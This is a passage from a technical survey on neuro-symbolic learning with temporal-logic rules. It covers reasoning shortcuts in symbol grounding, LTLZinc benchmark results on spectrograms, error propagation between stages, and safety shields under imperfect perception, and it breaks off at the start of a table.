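G(b₀ → b₂) ∧ G(b₁ → b₃).

Exchanging only b₀ and b₁ changes the rule, because it would put brick 0 on brick 3. Exchanging only b₂ and b₃ also changes it. Exchanging both pairs together, however, only swaps the two halves of the formula. The expected accuracy is then either 100% or 0%, and a designer who tests one pair of symbols at a time will find no problem.

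Testing for swaps, even several at once, can miss a shortcut. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give an example in which three numbers follow each other in a circle. A traffic light that goes from green to amber to red and back to green is a temporal version. Swapping any two colours breaks this order, but reading green as amber, amber as red and red as green preserves it. The 2023 definition covers only swaps, while the 2024 definition also covers rotations like this one.

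Three renamings preserve every verdict on the driving rule: the network can swap "tired" and "blocked", report both as "tired", or report both as "blocked". Several of the rule's symbols can be true at once, and a network that sees the whole scene can also misread particular combinations of them. Six of the eight combinations contain a tired driver or a blocked road. The network can read each of these as any of the three among the six that have the same speed, without changing any verdict. This allows 3⁶ = 729 readings, only one of which is correct.

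### Searching 3,125 maps

With five symbols, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 maps from symbols to symbols, including the one that changes nothing. Checking a map directly requires comparing the original formula with the renamed one over infinitely many traces. Umili and colleagues devised a faster search, which assumes that exactly one symbol is true at each step.

The search gives each map its own list of test traces, starting with all traces of length one. In each round, it runs the automaton on each trace and on its renamed version, and compares the outputs. It discards the map after a single mismatch, because longer traces cannot undo a failure on a shorter one. If the map passes, the search extends its traces by one symbol and repeats the test.

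Two rules keep the lists short. If both runs have reached states they can never leave, and their outputs agree, no continuation can make them differ, so the search stops extending that trace. If a new symbol leaves both runs in the states they were already in, the longer trace adds no information, so the search drops it. The maps that remain once no list can grow are the unremovable ones.

The task F a ∧ F b requires visits to a and b in either order. A map that sends a to c passes on all traces of length one, since none of them completes the task. It fails on "a, b", which becomes "c, b". The map that exchanges a and b turns "a, b" into "b, a". Both traces complete the task permanently, so "a, b" does not need to be extended. The trace "a, a" does not need to be extended either, because the second visit changes neither run.

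Umili and colleagues applied the search to eight tasks in two classes. Tasks in the first class only require visiting places, while those in the second also include places to avoid. The last column of the table follows from the formulas and gives the number of different ways the surviving maps interpret the symbols in the formula.

| Class | Task | Surviving maps | Readings of the mentioned symbols |
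|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F a ∧ F b | 54 | 2 |
| 1 | F a ∧ F b ∧ F c | 24 | 6 |
| 1 | F(a ∧ F b) | 27 | 1 |
| 1 | F(a ∧ F b) ∧ F c | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | F a ∧ F b ∧ G¬c | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | F a ∧ F b ∧ G¬c ∧ G¬d | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G¬c | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G¬c ∧ G¬d | 4 | 4 |

On average, 27.3 maps survive for the first class and 6 for the second. These figures include the correct map, so the number of shortcuts is one lower in each case. The search took 0.6 seconds on average for the first class and 0.2 for the second, compared with 435 and 400 seconds for brute force.

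The last column does not support Umili and colleagues' conclusion that harder tasks leave fewer shortcuts. Most of the 54 maps for F a ∧ F b differ only in how they map c, d and e, which the task never mentions and which the network can confuse in 3³ = 27 ways without any effect. Among the mentioned symbols, the only possible confusion is the exchange of a and b. If we count only confusions among mentioned symbols, the order of the two classes reverses, with averages of 2.5 and 3.75, because the network does not need to distinguish two places if the task forbids both. The raw number is also hard to interpret. The 2024 paper calls it relatively low, while Marconato and colleagues, including Umili, call it extremely high.

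The search also suits these tasks better than the driving rule. Progress on a visit is permanent, so every trace soon reaches a state in which nothing more can happen. The driving automaton can move back and forth between "nothing pending" and "caution pending" forever, so neither stopping rule would end the search. The search could fix this by recording which pairs of states it has already examined, because what happens next depends only on the current states of the two runs. With three states, there are only nine pairs to record.

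### An agent that learns the task and the symbols together

Neural Reward Machines are designed for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In one task, the agent must visit a pickaxe, a patch of lava and a door in any order. The current image shows where the agent is, but not where it has been. An ordinary reward machine keeps track of the agent's progress by running an automaton for the task alongside it, but this requires knowing which symbol is true in each image.

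A Neural Reward Machine has a network estimate the symbols instead. If pₜ(i) is the network's probability for symbol i at step t, the row of state probabilities qₜ is

qₜ = Σᵢ pₜ(i) × qₜ₋₁Mᵢ,

where the matrix Mᵢ contains the automaton's transitions for symbol i. This is NeSyA's update for the case in which exactly one symbol is true at each step. The agent chooses its actions from the current observation together with qₜ. After every 120 episodes, the symbol network trains on the recorded observations, so that the rewards the machine predicts match the rewards the agent received.

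Rewarding only finished tasks would teach the network very little. A failed episode would give no information, and a successful one would show only that the last place visited was the pickaxe, the lava or the door. Umili and colleagues therefore made the reward depend on how many transitions remain before the task is complete, as in the earlier grid-world experiment.

The experiments compared three agents over 10,000 episodes, with five runs for each task. One used a recurrent network and had no knowledge of the task, one used an ordinary reward machine with the correct symbols, and one used a Neural Reward Machine. The Neural Reward Machine agent's rewards fell between those of the other two and came close to those of the agent with the correct symbols, especially when the observations were coordinates rather than images. The recurrent agent often settled early on a poor strategy.

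High rewards do not show that the agent recognises the symbols, though, because an agent that confuses the pickaxe with the door still visits both and earns the full reward. According to Marconato and colleagues, such shortcuts do no harm within a single task but can harm transfer to new ones. That matters for *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026), which uses Neural Reward Machines to learn symbols for agents that should carry out tasks they were not trained on. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) learns the automaton as well as the symbols from experience, given the true number of symbols. The user then does not have to write a formula, but the learned symbols have no names.

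### Formula, data or failed training

A network can classify sequences well but recognise symbols badly for different reasons, which need different fixes. The formula causes the problem with "tired" and "blocked", but limited data can cause it too. Suppose that in every training drive the car slows down correctly for blocked roads, and all the violations involve tired drivers on clear roads. No label then depends on "blocked", so the network can ignore obstacles. A single sequence in which an alert driver speeds past a blockage would expose the error, but recording one on a real road would be dangerous.

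In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) similarly distinguish networks that satisfy the constraints without doing the intended task from networks that learn wrong concepts from biased data.

In the third case, the labels contain enough information, but training fails to find a good solution. The Product version of ∂LTLf learned to recognise most images, while the Gödel version, trained on the same labels, reached only 19.9% grounding accuracy. Its sequence accuracy was 86.2%, so the failure can be mistaken for a learned shortcut. Buying more labels may waste money in such a case.

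A network may also never learn a shortcut that the formula and the data both permit. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) trained networks to read digits, using the results of arithmetic as labels, and looked for misreadings that left the result correct. All 94 occurred in multiplication by 0, where the other factor can be read as any digit without changing the result. Twelve other results also allowed wrong readings that the networks could have represented, but no network produced any. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 took over the role of 0, all the errors moved to 7. The driving rule has a similar weak point, because once the driver is tired, the verdict is the same whether or not the road is blocked.

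The groundability search can therefore show that a formula leaves two symbols indistinguishable, but not how often training will confuse them. Measuring that requires checking the trained network against labelled images. When such labels are unavailable, Marconato and colleagues suggest training several networks and comparing them. If they all classify sequences accurately but assign different symbols to the same images, at least some of them have learned a shortcut. Agreement is weaker evidence that they have learned the correct symbols, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

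### How many direct labels are enough?

The most direct remedy is to label some individual images. One image of a tired driver on a clear road, labelled "tired, not blocked", rules out swapping the two symbols. One labelled brick is also enough for the gate, because correcting any of the four readings determines the other three. Takemura and colleagues prove that ruling out k wrong maps requires at least ⌈log_r(k + 1)⌉ labels, where r is the number of possible values for each label. Labelling every symbol on which the maps disagree is sufficient. In one of their examples, with eight possible maps between four digits, two well-chosen labels identify the correct map.

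These numbers assume that a label fixes a symbol's meaning in every image, but a flexible network can learn the labelled image and still misread others. Excluding all 728 wrong readings of the driving rule would require a label for each of the six ambiguous combinations, because correcting one does not constrain the other five. Each additional symbol doubles the number of combinations, and Marconato and colleagues note that annotators must cover all of them in the worst case.

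Takemura and colleagues tested automatic repair on eight benchmarks. Their program finds a wrong map, fixes one symbol on which that map differs from the correct one, and repeats. Four tasks with handwritten digits needed one or two fixed symbols. BDD-OIA, the dashcam task from the section on probabilities, needed all 21 of its symbols fixed. On SDD-OIA, a related driving benchmark, the program still had not removed all the shortcuts after 100 rounds. These driving results probably exaggerate the difficulty, because the analysis used only two to eight artificial examples per task, and a full training set would exclude more maps. The 21 symbols are also partly redundant, since Xu found that four of them completely determine a fifth, "road clear".

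A variant that needs fewer labels uses a few typical labelled examples of each symbol, called prototypes, and makes the network classify new images by their similarity to them. If the images of each symbol form a separate cluster in the network's internal representation, one example per symbol can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling. This condition is hard to meet in traffic scenes. In the results that Marconato and colleagues collected, neither prototypes nor ordinary image labels prevented every shortcut on BDD-OIA.

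### More rules, more steps, separate cameras

A second rule can provide the missing information without any image labels. If each training drive also has a label for the alert rule, the network can no longer swap "tired" and "blocked", because the new label depends only on tiredness. Someone has to supply that second label for every drive. Some ambiguity remains, because when the driver is tired, neither rule depends on whether the road is blocked. Settling that would require a third rule that mentions only "blocked".

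It is easy to choose an additional task that still doesn't tell the symbols apart. Marconato and colleagues discuss a network that learns digits from the sum and the product of 4 and 5, and of 3 and 2. Reading every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 changes neither the sum nor the product, so the correct reading is not the only one that fits both results, although they state that it is. Running a search like the one in *Neural Reward Machines* on the combined rules would find this swap, and it takes far less work than collecting labels that turn out not to help.

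Labels at every step cannot remove a shortcut that renames symbols without changing the verdict on any trace. Every beginning of a trace is itself a trace, so the renaming also preserves the verdict at each step. In the driving example, even a label for the automaton's exact state would not help, because both hazards lead to "caution pending". Step labels can still exclude shortcuts that come from limited data, and they make training easier by showing where in a sequence an error occurred. A simulated environment can produce them automatically, while a person would have to go through each recording step by step.

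For the driving rule, the easiest remedy may be to give each network a separate input. If one network's input shows only the driver and another's shows only the road, the first cannot classify a blocked road as a tired driver. If the sequences also cover all combinations, the correct reading is the only one of the 729 that fits the labels. Marconato and colleagues call this approach disentanglement and point out that it requires separate inputs for separate objects. If a single road camera captures both pedestrians and traffic lights, the system would first need a reliable way to locate each, and mistakes in that step would introduce new errors.

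### Admitting that the symbols are ambiguous

If no label that is practical to collect can distinguish the symbols, a network's output can at least show which ones it may have confused. For a tired driver on a clear road, the network would ideally give probability 0.5 to "tired, not blocked" and 0.5 to "blocked, not tired". A system that treats the symbols as independent cannot represent this distribution, as with the pairs of digits in the section on probabilities, and training pushes it towards one of the two readings.

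BEARS, the ensemble method from the same section, avoids this by training several networks with an additional loss that encourages them to label the symbols differently. Some might label the tired driver correctly and others as a blocked road, but each would still give the correct output for the driving rule. Their average is uncertain about the two hazards and confident about speed. Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten networks are enough in practice, which still multiplies the computation needed to train and run the system. The ensemble does not learn which labelling is correct. A controller for the alert rule would receive a value near 0.5 for "tired" whenever either hazard appeared, and its designer would have to decide what the car should do in that case.

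This uncertainty can also help decide which images a person should label. Marconato and colleagues report that requesting labels for the symbols the ensemble is least certain about repairs shortcuts with fewer labels than using a single network's confidence, which is often high even for symbols it confuses.

Background knowledge can sometimes replace the person. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) adds general knowledge about the concepts as a soft preference during training, without labels for individual concepts. This improved results only when the knowledge resolved an ambiguity left by the task labels. Knowledge that applies equally to tired drivers and blocked roads would not help tell them apart.

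## A test of safety rules on sound spectrograms

Most of the experiments so far used digits, clothing or emojis. In *Neuro-Symbolic Learning from Temporal Sequences in Safety-Critical Systems* (2025), Lorello, Carnevali and colleagues tested whether a system could judge from sound if three rule patterns well known in safety engineering were satisfied. Although the system was given the exact rules and trained with labels for each intermediate result as well as for the verdict, it judged one of the three rules no better than chance.

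Lorello and colleagues' motivating example has two sensors, A and B, each in one of ten states, and each state has a characteristic sound. Whenever A is in state 4, B must be in state 7 at the same step or later. The network receives each sound as a spectrogram, an image showing how strong each frequency is at each moment. They used this simple rule only to choose their training settings, then tested three harder rules.

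The spectrograms come from UrbanSound-Spectrogram, a public collection of city noises, rather than from a safety-critical system. The collection's ten classes stand in for the states of a machine.

### How LTLZinc builds a sequence

The sequences come from LTLZinc (Lorello, Manginas and colleagues, 2025), a generator that turns a temporal rule and a collection of images into a labelled dataset. The user supplies an LTLf formula whose symbols are relations between images, such as "the first digit is smaller than the second". The generator builds the formula's automaton and takes a random walk through it from the initial state. To produce a sequence that breaks the rule, it backs up and tries another path whenever the walk ends in an accepting state. Each transition on the path determines which relations must hold at that step. A constraint solver lists every combination of image classes that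 fits, and the generator picks one at random and samples an image for each class.

Because the generator chose the path, it can label the class of each image, the truth of each relation, the state of the automaton after each step, and the verdict.

Purely random walks would often give uninformative sequences. Suppose the images show animals, plants and objects, and the rule requires at least one plant. A third of the walks would satisfy the rule at the first step, and later images could not change the result. LTLZinc can therefore reduce the chance that a walk enters such a final state early. This makes the sequences more useful for training, but the frequency of events in them then reflects the generator's settings, not how often they occur in a real machine.

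The generator also draws new images at every step, so this test does not reproduce the persistent frame-to-frame errors described in the section on probabilities.

### Four stages with four sets of labels

The system judges a sequence in four stages:

1. ResNet18, a standard image network, estimates the class of each spectrogram.
2. DeepProbLog calculates the probability that each relation between the spectrograms holds.
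3. An automaton module of the kind described in earlier sections uses these probabilities to update its state.
4. The system adds up the values of the accepting states to get the verdict.

For comparison, Lorello and colleagues built a purely neural version. It has the same image network, but a small network learns the relations and a recurrent network learns the changes of state. Both versions receive the same labels, so the main difference is whether the system is given the relations and the rule or has to learn them.

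Each dataset has 1,000 sequences of 10 to 25 steps, with three spectrograms per step. The sequences are split into 800 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. The first training pass uses only the image labels. Up to seven more passes use a separate loss for each stage, with the image loss given a tenth of the weight of the others.

### The three rules in words

Let X, Y and Z be the class numbers, from 0 to 9, of the three spectrograms at one step. The rules use four relations:

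- p: X + Y has the same last digit as Z.
- q: all three numbers are different.
- r: the numbers rise from X to Z, or fall from X to Z.
- s: Y equals either X or Z, but X and Z differ.

The sounds are numbered arbitrarily, so this arithmetic has no physical meaning. It stands in for relations such as "these two vehicles are about to collide", which also depend on several observations at once.

"Immediate failure", G(r → G¬p), means that from the moment r occurs, p must never occur. "Liveness", G(p → F s), means that every p needs an s at the same step or later. "Real-time response" means that, from an occurrence of q until the next r, every p needs an s before that r. For example, suppose q means that a machine starts, r that it stops, p that a part overheats and s that the cooling comes on. If a part overheats while the machine is running, the cooling must come on before the machine stops.

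Despite its name, the "real-time response" rule sets no fixed time limit. The interval can last one step or twenty, and the cooling may come on at any point in it. If r never occurs, the rule is not violated, even if an overheating part is never cooled.

The liveness rule also shows why labels at every stage help. Suppose a network multiplies every class number by 3 and keeps the last digit, so that it reads 1 as 3 and 4 as 2. If X + Y had the same last digit as Z before, it still does, and different numbers remain different. This renaming therefore changes neither p nor s, so every sequence gets the same verdict as before. Multiplying by 7 or 9 has the same effect. A network trained only on sequence labels could learn any of these three wrong readings, but the image labels rule them out.

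### Known rules, poor verdicts

The table shows the average accuracy on the test set over three runs, with the neuro-symbolic system first and the neural one second.

| Rule | Images | Relations | Automaton state | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate failure | 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.57 | 0.63 / 0.50 |
| Liveness | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.83 / 0.72 | 0.69 / 0.64 | 0.71 / 0.59 |
| Real-time response | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.85 / 0.76 | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.52 / 0.50 |

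Guessing the verdict would score 0.50. On two of the rules, the neural system scored 0.50 with no variation between runs, as it would if it gave every sequence in a balanced test set the same answer. Knowing the rule clearly helped with immediate failure and liveness. Lorello and colleagues write that the neuro-symbolic system significantly outperformed the neural one on every task, but this does not hold for the verdicts on real-time response, where the gap is 0.02 and the standard deviation between runs is 0.07. With only 100 test sequences, chance can also easily shift a score by 0.05.

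The relation scores look better than they are. If all 1,000 combinations of three numbers were equally common, p would hold in 100 of them, s in 180, r in 240 and q in 720. A system that ignored the images and always gave the more common answer for each relation would be right 80% of the time on average. The figure for these datasets may differ because the generator does not draw all combinations equally often, but the published baseline of 0.50 for random answers is probably too low. At an image accuracy of 0.80, the system reads all three spectrograms correctly only about half the time.

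Lorello and colleagues attribute the poor verdicts to severe overfitting in the third stage, where the system learned to predict the automaton's state on the training sequences but not on new ones, although the relations generalised well. The automaton comes from the rule and its transitions don't change during training, so any overfitting must come mainly from the image network. The network may have memorised the training images well enough to keep the automaton in the right states on the training sequences, but then made enough mistakes on new images to put it in the wrong states.

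Such mistakes are harder to recover from under some rules than others. In the automaton for immediate failure, one false report of p after r leads to the "violated" state, and no later observation can correct it. If the system reports p falsely in 5% of steps, the chance of at least one false report in the twelve steps after r is 46%. Real-time response also has a "violated" state. Liveness has none, and any s removes the effect of earlier errors. Liveness also had the best verdicts, although three rules are too few to establish a pattern.

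For a safety engineer, the biggest gap in these results is that they report accuracy without separating missed violations from false alarms. On 50 sequences that follow a rule and 50 that break it, a system would score 0.63 if it caught every violation but raised 37 false alarms, or if it raised no false alarms but missed 37 violations.

### Six tasks, and a rerun that reversed some results

The four-stage design comes from a study that Lorello and colleagues presented at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2025. The study used images of digits and clothing, which are much easier to recognise than spectrograms. Each of the six tasks had 400 sequences of 10 to 20 steps, with 40 for testing, and every stage again had labels. For the relations, the symbolic version used Scallop, another language that combines networks with logic programs. Lorello and colleagues later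 repeated the experiments with 50 passes through the training data instead of 20.

Each result in the table consists of the verdict accuracies of three systems: one fully neural, one with symbolic relations and a neural state predictor, and one with symbolic relations and a symbolic state predictor. Clothing classes are numbered alphabetically, so a rule can compare them too.

| Task | Rule | First study | Longer rerun |
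|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y < Z exactly when V, W and X match two steps later | 0.90 / 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.92 / 0.50 |
| 2 | After Y < Z three times in a row, V, W and X match | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.67 | 0.88 / 0.88 / 0.71 |
| 3 | X < Y + Z until the next step has three different digits | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.63 | 0.45 / 0.45 / 0.95 |
| 4 | Task 3 with one digit and two items of clothing | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.67 | 0.47 / 0.52 / 0.90 |
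| 5 | W + X = Y + Z at every other step | 0.50 / 0.80 / 0.71 | 0.80 / 0.98 / 0.60 |
| 6 | X + Y = Z alternates with X + Y = 2Z | 0.48 / 0.62 / 0.76 | 0.73 / 0.83 / 0.52 |

In the first study, the fully symbolic version gave the best verdicts, or tied for best, on every task except the fifth. Symbolic relations helped most with arithmetic. On task 5, the neural system judged the relation W + X = Y + Z correctly 57% of the time, compared with 96% for the version with Scallop. The neural network read digits well but evidently did not learn to add them from a few hundred sequences.

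Training on Task 3 was unstable. The fully symbolic version averaged 0.63 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.28, and its image accuracy averaged only 0.43. The image network had already been trained on image labels for five passes, so in the failed runs the later training must have destroyed what it had learned. A run that converged reached 0.91, while every other type of system stayed at chance level. Lorello and colleagues conclude that relational reasoners become unstable when a temporal reasoner follows them.

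The longer rerun solved that problem, with task 3 now reaching 0.95, but on tasks 5 and 6 only a few of the tested settings converged. The averages leave out runs that diverged, so they overstate how reliable the method is. The exact automaton, which has the state changes built in, also no longer performed best overall. On four of the six tasks, a network that had to learn the state changes gave better verdicts.

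The rules in those four tasks apply at every step, so a single false report can send the exact automaton to "violated" for good. A learned state predictor can recover from a wrong report if later observations contradict it. The rules in tasks 3 and 4 use "until", which usually settles the verdict early, before many errors can occur. This explanation fits the results on sequences of 50 to 100 steps, where the fully symbolic version fell from 0.71 to 0.57 on task 2 but stayed at about 0.95 on task 3. The explanation is incomplete, though, because the first study reached 0.91 on task 1 with almost the same accuracy on the relations.

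### What gets lost between two stages

Even correct image probabilities can lead to wrong state probabilities. Lorello and colleagues give an example with three images, A, B and C. The network gives A a probability of 0.5 of being a 2, 0.3 of being a 4 and 0.1 of being a 6. It gives B a probability of 0.8 of being a 1, 0.1 of being a 3 and 0.1 of being a 4. The relation "double" is true if A is twice B or B is twice C, and the relation "different" is true if A and B are not equal. One of the automaton's transitions requires both relations to be false.

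A and B can be equal only if both are 4, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. In that case "double" is also false, given the possible values of C, so the correct probability of the transition is 0.03. But the relation stage passes on only two probabilities, 0.41 for "double" and 0.97 for "different". The automaton therefore treats the two relations as independent, although they concern the same images, and multiplies 0.59 by 0.03 to get 0.018.

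Scallop's settings cause a much larger error. To save time, Lorello and colleagues had it keep, for each relation, only the most probable reading of the images that makes the relation true. This gives probabilities of 0.32 for "double" and 0.40 for "different", and the automaton then calculates 0.68 × 0.60 = 0.41, more than thirteen times the correct value.

The spectrogram system uses DeepProbLog, which considers all readings and so avoids the second error, but the system can still make the first. For example, the relations r and s can never hold together, because r requires three different numbers and s requires two equal ones. If each has a probability of 0.5, an automaton that multiplies these probabilities gives the impossible combination a probability of 0.25. Of the three rules, real-time response is the most vulnerable to this error because it uses all four relations, which may partly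 explain its poor results.

A single module that calculated the transition probabilities directly from the image classes would avoid both errors, but Lorello and colleagues leave it to future work because it would be harder to scale and train. For now, they rely on labels for the intermediate stages and on temperature scaling.

### When hesitation does more harm than error

Lorello and colleagues replaced the image network with two artificial ones to study how noise spreads. The "flip" version gives a random label in a set share of cases and the correct label otherwise, always with full confidence. The "confidence" version always ranks the correct label first but spreads some of the probability over the other labels. At a noise level of 10%, the correct label gets a random probability between 0.9 and 1.

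With the flip version, accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased. With the confidence version, a little noise had almost no effect, but more noise often reduced accuracy below that of the flip version. On task 4, 10% noise was enough to reduce the confidence version to random guessing. A classifier that makes some errors but always has high confidence can therefore lead to better verdicts than one that is always right with low confidence. Using fuzzy or probabilistic automata made almost no difference.

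A simple rule reproduces this pattern. Suppose a road must stay clear for 20 steps, and it does. A detector that confidently reports an obstacle in 5% of steps leads to the right verdict in 36% of such sequences (0.95²⁰), and one that does so in 10% of steps leads to the right verdict in 12%. A detector that gives "clear" an average probability of 0.975 gives the rule a total probability of about 0.975²⁰ = 0.60, which is above 0.5, so nearly all its verdicts are right. If its average is 0.95, the total is about 0.36 and nearly all its verdicts are wrong, even though it ranked "clear" first at every step.

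The hesitant detector is badly calibrated, because it is never wrong and its outputs should therefore be 1. If an output of 0.95 meant an error in one case out of twenty, independently at each step, 0.36 would be the correct probability that the road stayed clear. The experiment is therefore evidence against underconfident networks, not against probabilistic reasoning. Rounding each output before it reaches the automaton would give the hesitant detector a perfect score, but it would also discard the network's uncertainty when it is justified. Temperature scaling, the only trainable part of these systems, could in principle raise the outputs to the right level, but it improved the results only slightly.

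Noise did more damage when it was added to the images than when it was added after the relations were computed. Each relation combines several images, so small uncertainties about each image become a larger uncertainty about the relation, and the automaton accumulates that uncertainty over time.

### Why later benchmarks report higher accuracy

In 2026 Andreoni and colleagues trained similar systems with only one label per sequence, and their best version still recognised at least 85% of the images. Their tasks, although built on LTLZinc, were very different from the earlier ones, which may explain why labels at every stage were often not enough in the earlier results.

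Their most important change was to remove the relations. Each symbol now represents the class of a single image, such as "the first image shows a 3". With relations, training starts very badly because an untrained network gives each of ten digits a probability of about 0.1. X + Y = Z then gets a low probability whatever the images show, and the automaton receives almost the same input at every step. Lorello and colleagues found that training diverged on all but very simple tasks unless the image network had some training on its own first.

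The other changes also made the images easier to learn. Andreoni and colleagues used two to eight classes, whereas most of the six tasks used ten. Their main experiments had 1,000 sequences, more than twice as many as the six-task study, and the sequences were much shorter, at two to ten steps. They also used images of digits and clothing, which are easier to learn than spectrograms. The image network in the spectrogram study reached only about 0.80 even with a label for every image.

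The fuzzy automaton from the LTLZinc code worked well when Andreoni and colleagues ran it on their own tasks, so the software was not the problem. On average, it classified 93% to 100% of the sequences of two to ten steps correctly, and at least 83% of the longer ones. But purely neural systems also scored 73% to 100% on the short sequences, probably because many of the labels were easy to guess. A score of 0.96 in one benchmark therefore cannot be compared directly with 0.71 in the other.

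Andreoni and colleagues criticise LTLZinc's original tasks because a system can fail on them through poor relational reasoning, temporal reasoning or both, and the result does not show which. Labels for automaton states also exclude methods that use no automaton, and such labels rarely exist in practice. Their own version is a better test of temporal reasoning alone. However, many safety rules concern distances between vehicles or differences between sensors, and for those, results on the harder original tasks are more relevant.

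All these systems evaluate complete recordings, and their verdicts don't trigger any action. A controller acting during the sequence would need the automaton's current state, which the spectrogram system got wrong at 31% to 52% of steps, depending on the rule.

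## Blocking unsafe actions when perception may be wrong

A shield can block an action before it breaks the rule, unlike a classifier of finished recordings. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield for a simulated aircraft that uses a neural network to estimate its position on a taxiway from camera images. Because the estimate may be wrong, the shield considers a set of possible positions and permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. The design builds on an older kind of shield that needs to know the exact state.

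### Keeping a water tank from overflowing

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the classical method with a 100-litre water tank. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open. The temporal rule requires that the tank never run dry or fill completely, and that the valve keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

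To compute the shield, they translate the rule into an automaton similar to the one for the driving rule. A second automaton describes which water levels can follow the current one under each valve setting, without assigning probabilities. Together, the two automata form a game with 602 states, in which the controller chooses the valve setting and the environment chooses the flow. An algorithm then finds the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if every possible result lies in this region.

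The shield can therefore act well before a violation. It permits opening the valve at 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow add at most 6 litres, but blocks opening it above that level, because the tank could be full before the valve is allowed to close again.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the rule holds as long as the tank behaves as the second automaton allows. They also prove that the shield blocks only actions that could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. Both results depend on the shield receiving the true water level. If the gauge shows 90 litres when the tank contains 96, the shield permits opening the valve, and the tank may overflow within three seconds.

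### Making dangerous actions less likely

Probabilistic logic shields, an earlier neuro-symbolic approach, account for uncertain perception (Yang, Marra and colleagues, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, 2023). A neural network estimates the probability of each relevant fact, and a logic program calculates from these estimates how likely each action is to be safe. In the paper's example, there is an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

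The shield then changes the agent's policy, which gives the probability of choosing each action in each state:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s).

Here π(a | s) is the original probability of action a in state s, and P_π(safe | s) is the average safety of the original policy. To simplify the example, suppose the car accelerates or brakes with probability 0.5 each, and braking is always safe. The average safety is 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.64. The shield lowers the probability of accelerating to 0.14 / 0.64 = 0.22 and raises the probability of braking to 0.78, which increases the average safety to 0.84.

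Yang and colleagues prove that this reweighting never makes a policy less safe in any state. However, the proof uses the program's probabilities, so it doesn't cover cases where the network underestimates the probability of an obstacle. The shield also makes acceleration less likely but doesn't rule it out. Because the formula is differentiable, the agent can learn with the shield in place.

The shield normally judges only the next action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) extends shielding to decisions that last several steps and notes that writing future transitions into the logic program can be cumbersome.

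### From nine images to a prediction set

Scarbro and colleagues use conformal prediction, which uses a calibration set of labelled images not used in training to measure how far the network's outputs can be trusted. The outputs do not have to be correct probabilities.

Suppose the calibration set has nine images of a taxiway. The score of an image is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the aircraft's true position, so a high score means a bad prediction. In ascending order, the scores are

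0.04, 0.07, 0.10, 0.16, 0.21, 0.30, 0.48, 0.75, 0.90.

For a coverage of 1 − α with n images, the threshold is the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. With nine images and a coverage of 80%, this is rank ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the threshold is 0.75. The prediction set for a new image contains every position whose score is at most 0.75, or equivalently whose probability is at least 0.25. If the network gives 0.55 to "centre", 0.30 to "slightly left", 0.10 to "slightly right" and 0.05 to "far left", the set is {centre, slightly left}.

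The true position is in the set exactly when the new image's score is at most 0.75. The method assumes that the ten images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent images from the same source meet this condition. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10 among the ten scores (ignoring ties), and it is at most 0.75 when its rank is 8 or lower. The probability of this is 8/10 however good or bad the network is, although a bad network produces larger sets.

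Higher coverage needs more images. With nine images, 95% coverage would require the tenth-smallest score, which does not exist, so the set would have to include every position. 99% coverage needs at least 99 images, and 99.5% needs at least 199.

Coverage is also only an average over all images. If an obstacle appears in 1% of images, the sets could miss it every time and still have 99% coverage. According to the tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), no method can guarantee the same coverage for each input without assumptions about the data. The next section covers error bounds that vary with the state, which partly address this.

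### When no action is safe in every possible state

Scarbro and colleagues first build a shield for an aircraft that knows its state. For each state s and action a, they compute the risk σ(s, a), the probability that the aircraft reaches an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps after taking a, assuming it makes the safest possible choices from then on. The shield permits the action if σ(s, a) ≤ λ, where λ is a limit the designer chooses. The conformal shield permits an action only if this first shield permits it in every state in the prediction set.

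In their model, the aircraft carries out a command correctly 90% of the time and otherwise does one of the other two actions, with a probability of 5% each. It fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns further in a direction it is already pointing. For an aircraft at the left edge, these rules give the following probabilities of failing in the very next step:

| Aircraft points | Turn left | Go straight | Turn right |
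|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Straight ahead | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Right | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Suppose λ is 0.2 and the shield checks only the next step. If the prediction set contains "left" and "straight ahead", the shield permits only a right turn. If the set contains "left" and "right", no action is safe in both states, so the shield permits none.

The experiments end a run when the aircraft gets stuck. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that in practice it could take another image, stop or alert a human operator. Stopping may work well on a taxiway, but an aircraft about to land could not stop.

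### What Scarbro and colleagues prove

The table lists the possible guarantees, where T is the number of steps in a run.

| Guarantee | Conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|
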